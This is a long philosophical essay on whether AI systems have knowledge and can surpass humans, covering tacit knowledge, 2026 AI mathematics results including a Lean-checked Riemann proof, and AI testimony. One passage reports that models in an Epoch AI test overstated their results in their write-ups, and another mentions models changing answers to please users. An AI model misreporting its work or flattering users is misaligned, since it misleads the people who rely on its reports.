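Thalmann considers whether an idealised neural network, which he calls CLERE, has tacit knowledge, since a trained network does many things that it can't put into rules. He accepts that it has know-how in a thin sense, because it reliably succeeds within the domain of its training, but he denies that it has tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, for three reasons. First, its internal features contribute to an output, but it doesn't attend *through* them to anything that means something to it. Second, it has no body, and nothing is at stake for it if it fails. Third, being hard to interpret isn't the same as knowing something tacitly, because otherwise any sufficiently messy program would have tacit knowledge.

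The last reason is the most convincing. The strength of the others depends on how much of Polanyi's theory one accepts. They would also be hard to test, because no measurement of a network would show that an output meant something to it.

Thalmann uses Collins's categories to draw more practical conclusions. Some of what seems mysterious about networks is relational, meaning that people could find it out but haven't yet. He cites networks that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied partly on marks that showed which hospital had taken the picture. Neither the doctors nor the developers had noticed. Like Susie, such a network gets the result it is supposed to get by relying on something irrelevant, and it will fail when it is used at another hospital. Other knowledge in networks resembles the bicycle rule. A developer can print out a complete description of the network, listing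 every weight, but no human could use it to diagnose a patient.

On collective tacit knowledge, Thalmann considers whether a model could stay in touch with a community by training continually on new data. He thinks not, partly because platforms and developers select the data, and partly because nobody can hold a model responsible, promote it or exclude it as they could a colleague. He concludes that the knowledge belongs mainly to the whole practice in which people train, check and correct the system.

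That may be the right description of an X-ray classifier, whose developers choose its task and mark its answers. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because human engineers depend on a practice too. The designer of the 6-metre floor didn't measure the stiffness of timber or derive beam theory, and other people will check her drawings, but she still knows that a 200 mm joist would sag too much. Unlike a model, she can lose her licence if she gets it wrong. That is a good reason to want her signature on the drawings, but her knowledge doesn't seem to depend on it, since she will know just as much about beams the day after she retires.

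## Whether AI can surpass humans in knowledge

The engineer who designed the 6-metre floor can answer far fewer questions about drugs, history and most other subjects than a leading language model can. Whether AI has surpassed her in knowledge depends on what "surpass" means. It could mean any of four things:

- The system has *more true answers*. It can say that aspirin lowers fever, and also list the doses and side effects of thousands of other drugs.
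- Its answers are *more reliable*. A pharmacist who answers 50 questions correctly and declines another 950 is more reliable than a model that answers all 1,000 and gets 900 right, although the model gives 18 times as many true answers.
- It makes *new discoveries*, which means finding out things that nobody knew.
- It has *deeper explanations*. When John Vane showed in 1971 how aspirin works, doctors already knew that it lowered fever. He told them why.

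The comparison also depends on whether we mean individuals or people collectively. A model can answer more questions correctly than any one person without knowing anything that people collectively don't, but a discovery has to be new to everyone.

### What people have claimed

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that "GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person does". He was comparing how many true answers the model and a single person can give. Someone who thinks a model knows things only in the sense that an encyclopedia does could accept that comparison and object only to the word "knows".

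Other claims are about discovery. The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind that proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2026) claims more broadly, in *Välkommen till singulariteten!* ("Welcome to the Singularity!"), that AI already does, or soon will, outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to assess. This claim covers reliability as well as discovery.

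Yudkowsky and Stenseke both limit their claims to what someone can test or assess. This makes the claims easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what makes one explanation deeper than another, because depth is hard to score.

### The recombination objection

Many people reply that a system without justification or a causal theory can only recombine what people already know. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg gave one of the most developed versions in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Asked whether the Earth moves, it would presumably say no, because nearly all its training text said so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

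1. A language model's probabilities reflect what people have written.
2. So it favours claims that existing text supports.
3. An important new idea usually has little support in existing text, and the available evidence may even count against it.
4. People can pursue such an idea anyway, because a causal theory tells them what would have to be true for it to work and which experiments to run.
5. A model has no such theory, so it can't get beyond its text.

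Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the record of failed attempts made pessimism reasonable. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the data they lacked. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between the brothers' belief and the existing evidence "data-belief asymmetry".

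The physicist David Deutsch puts more weight on explanation, and argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another god with another motive would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the details would ruin the explanation. It also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter, which the theory does not assume. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that no existing program could create explanations and that nobody would build one that could without first understanding how people do it.

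Deutsch follows Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, and he thinks it is a mistake to define knowledge as justified true belief. So his objection isn't that machines lack justification. His objection could also be refuted. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had chosen the problem and solved it. Deutsch said he thought he would.

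### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

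The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and had been open since 1859. In an account that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

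djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during this wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a long enough search can find without any new idea. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what people had found over the previous decade.

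So the simplest version of the objection, that the system only repeated what people already knew, is false. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis and had good evidence for it, but nobody *knew* it by the standards of mathematics, which require a proof.

Defenders can still say that the model only combined known *ideas*, and this is partly true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof also descends from an older argument by Stepanov, which settled an analogous problem. Stepanov's argument counts how many times over a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated it by linking together operations called theta lifts. Alpöge singles out as astonishing Claude's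 suggestion that, for a sum of length *X*, the chain should have √*X* links.

But mathematicians also recombine known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. He recognised one of his own tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. In a sense all mathematics is recombination, because every theorem follows from accepted axioms by accepted rules. If recombination can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then being able only to recombine doesn't limit an AI much.

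A better version of the objection is that AI can't invent new concepts. *AI can obviously create new knowledge* (2025) points out how easy it is to produce a new justified true belief. Claude, for example, worked out that renovating Washington's Union Station would cost about as much as half a billion pieces of avocado toast, which probably nobody had believed before. But the essay expresses doubt that a model trained on text without any hint of negative numbers would invent them. The results of 2026 don't settle whether AI can invent concepts, though some count against the objection. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is impractical to compute even slightly better approximations than the usual ones. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes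 the construction in the proof as completely new. A new construction is more than a rearrangement of old concepts, though it isn't quite a new concept.

Another question is whether AI can form beliefs that run ahead of the evidence. A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, forecasters expected one around 2035. Asked how likely a proof was within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Felin and Holweg would expect this kind of answer from the model of 1633. Yet other copies of Claude had been helping to find the proof. A model that gives conventional opinions may still find something unconventional when it can try thousands of steps and discard those that fail.

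Felin and Holweg can still point out that Alpöge supplied the belief that the problem was worth attempting and worked on it for months. OpenAI's staff also chose their 4,000 problems, although most of the published results came from a single prompt with no further human guidance. In both cases people decided what was worth knowing, and the model did much or all of the work to find it out.

### Physics, training methods and drugs

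Mathematical facts don't cause one another, so none of this tests whether a system needs a causal theory to discover things. Theoretical physics comes a little closer to testing that. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer that would take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the researchers then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

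A system with a true success rate of 90% would do this well only about one time in thirty, so the model's true rate is probably higher. It may already be more reliable than many physicists on problems of this kind. But someone else posed each problem and chose the theory to apply, so the result doesn't address Felin and Holweg's objection, which is about where theories come from.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to that question. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

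This looks like good evidence for Felin and Holweg. A researcher who wants a better training method needs some idea of why existing methods fall short, since trying things at random is inefficient. But Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already had information about the human method, and they did better without fully solving the task. So part of the difficulty must have been in carrying out the idea, not just in coming up with it. The overstated write-ups suggest that weighing one's own evidence honestly is another difficulty. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this for the model.

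Experimental science has no such checker. AI's clearest success in that field is AlphaFold 2, which isn't a language model. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and Beisbart notes that a high fraction are very accurate when compared with data. Biologists now have far more true answers than before, but a predicted shape doesn't explain how the protein folds into it.

Drug discovery shows how the work is divided between AI and experiment. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. If the drug works, AI deserves much of the credit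 for finding it, but the evidence for it came from measuring patients' lungs, and more computing would not have made them respond sooner.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini models, provides a purer example of recombination. In 2025 researchers at Imperial College London asked it why a certain kind of mobile DNA turns up in so many species of bacteria. After two days, its top suggestion was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. The researchers had already found this in the laboratory but hadn't published it. New Scientist then reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the same team that contained a large part of the answer. The remaining step was still a good hypothesis, and it was right, but the system couldn't establish that, as the researchers already had in the laboratory.

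### What a machine-checked proof justifies

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to read it all. Nobody has read it, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it a day after its release.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, whatever the proof is about and whoever wrote it.

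This makes it easy to overlook the question of what the proof proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of it even though it wasn't the intended statement.

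About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. In around 38 of 290 such cases, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, which is some evidence that checking proofs in Lean matters.

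Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any such proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all of them for Alpöge's:

1. *Is the statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
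3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory is consistent.

The last point matters because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

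All this is an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but an unusual one, because it includes facts about software and about what happened when people ran it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the four-colour theorem rests partly on something like an experiment, because its proof relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. The same is true here, although this experiment is so well controlled that it leaves less room for error than a human referee would.

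The checks don't explain *why* the hypothesis is true, so Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why applies almost perfectly. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Aaronson expects people to take years to distil its ideas. Alpöge, however, thinks someone will simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

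### Who knows the Riemann hypothesis?

Two days after the proof came out, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) observed that nobody had yet understood it. But people can know a theorem without following its proof. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of papers. By the standard mathematicians already apply to each other's work, anyone who has read about the checks on the new proof and understands what they involve now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, much as a patient who has read about the trials knows that aspirin lowers fever.

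Alpöge knows more than that. He can explain where the main ideas came from and why some of them were surprising, though he presumably hasn't read all 250,000 pages either. He is like the head of a very large laboratory who designed the project and trusts the staff's results.

Whether Claude knows the theorem depends on what "Claude" refers to. The bare network's weights didn't change when the proof was finished, so a copy in a new conversation would know of the theorem only if someone told it or it looked the proof up. The system of running copies, notes and proof checker that produced the argument has a better claim to knowledge, because it used a very reliable process and the proof is a reason on which the result depends. A reliabilist who grants that the system has beliefs should say that it knew the theorem, and an internalist has some reason to agree. Under the virtue standard, the system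 would have to share the credit with Alpöge, since neither he nor Claude would have succeeded in the same way alone. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will deny that the system knew anything, and will then have to say that the readers know a theorem that its discoverer, or co-discoverer, doesn't.

### Learning from a system that may know nothing

That last position is coherent, though it may sound odd. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately, because she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the available evidence best supports. Stella doesn't believe what she says, so on the standard analysis she doesn't know it, but her pupils can still learn it from her.

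On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no mental states, which would make their output "pseudotestimony". He proposes treating an AI system *as if* it were a human witness, as scientists use one thing to model another, rather than redefining testimony to include AI output. We list how the two are alike and unlike, and carry over a conclusion about people only if the relevant respects match. Stella's pupils can learn from her because her commitment to teaching what the evidence supports keeps her lessons accurate, whatever she believes herself. A model that reliably gives the right answer about aspirin is like her in that respect, but one that changes its answer to please the user is not, because Stella would teach the same lesson to a pupil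 who contradicted her.

This kind of learning seems to conflict with a principle called counter-closure, which holds that if you know something only because you inferred it from a premise, you must also know the premise. So if you infer that aspirin lowers fever from what a model "knows", and the model knows nothing, your belief seems not to count as knowledge.

One way out is to reject the principle. In an example from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted someone twice, and there are only 52. His premise is false, so he doesn't know that there are 53 people, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts. The other way out is to drop the troublesome premise, which a careful user doesn't need. She can reason that the model produced the claim that aspirin lowers fever, that its claims about common drugs are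 nearly always right, and that this one is therefore very probably true. She knows both premises, and neither is about the model's mind. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a similar reliabilist view, on which a system can produce justified outputs without understanding them as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

Bell also mentions a debate about whether AI can *generate* knowledge or only pass it on. With the aspirin claim, it passes on what the trials found. But nobody knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before Claude proved it, so Claude couldn't have been passing it on, and mathematicians could check the proof without trusting Claude. The hardest cases are in between, such as a new physics result that no program can check and that would take an expert a day to work through. Someone who accepts it is relying on the model's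 record. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of such work could disappear, leaving people with no fresh evidence that the model was still reliable.

### Must knowledge be human?

In October 2026 the magazine Svensk filosofi published an exchange about what would be left for people to do. Stenseke sketches three periods. In the first, philosophers find out whether AI does philosophy better than they do. In the second, they mostly read and verify what it writes. He thinks machines could check logic and decision theory themselves, but people would have to test ethics and political philosophy against human practice. In the third, the "monk age", progress exceeds human comprehension, and people contemplate the little that the machines leave behind.

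Tranvik (2026), in *Kunskap är mänskligt!* ("Knowledge Is Human!"), replies that this describes information, not knowledge. He argues that individuals with bodies and voices carry knowledge in particular social settings, and that automating the process strips it of meaning. As an example, he points to the growing number of references in research to sources that don't exist.

In a final reply, *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* ("Knowledge Can Stay Human, Even in the Singularity"), Stenseke accepts that knowledge as we know it depends on people of this kind, but argues that it should also explain the world and help us live in it. He adds that if all that mattered was that humans held and shared a belief, it would make no difference whether they believed the Earth was flat.

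This last argument isn't quite fair, because Tranvik can say that knowledge has to be human and true. But then his view has the same weakness as the claim that belief requires consciousness. If only humans can have knowledge, AI can't surpass them in knowledge however many theorems it proves, and we would need another word for what it has more of. Fake references are a real problem, but they show only that some systems are unreliable, and people invent things too.

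Tranvik is more convincing about what people want from knowledge. Having 17 million lines of verified code does not give mathematicians everything they want. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, and the mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. Aaronson makes the practical case that once people understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do new things, though he notes that the understanding could also be left to AI. Stenseke's monks would then still have plenty to discuss, but nobody would be relying on them for results.

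### Where the objection still applies

Even if the objection is correct, AI could have more true answers than people simply by collecting what others have found out, and the leading models passed every individual in this respect long ago. AI could also be right more often than an expert while using only the expert's own theories, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have been on some of the physics problems.

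The objection about discovery is wrong for mathematics, and Yudkowsky's phrase about what "you can definitely test" suggests why. When ideas can be tested cheaply and reliably, a system can try many bad ones and still find a good one. A causal theory matters more when each test is slow or expensive, because it helps a researcher choose the few ideas worth testing. Epoch AI's result fits this, but it comes from one task and two models, and the lung drug shows that AI can already help choose what to test. AI may therefore be at a disadvantage in experimental science, but it would be rash to assume that this will last.

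This objection is strongest against claims that AI has deeper explanations, where the record of 2026 is hardest to interpret. Only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with their prompts and a summary of what the model had tried, so for nearly all the rest, nobody outside the company can apply the test that Deutsch accepted. Most of what we know about how the Riemann proof was produced comes from Alpöge. Claude may understand why the hypothesis is true better than anyone alive, or it may have found a 17-million-line proof that works without having anything we would call an explanation. One way to find out would be to ask Claude for a proof that a number theorist could read in a month, and then see whether she could use its ideas on a problem that Claude had never been given.
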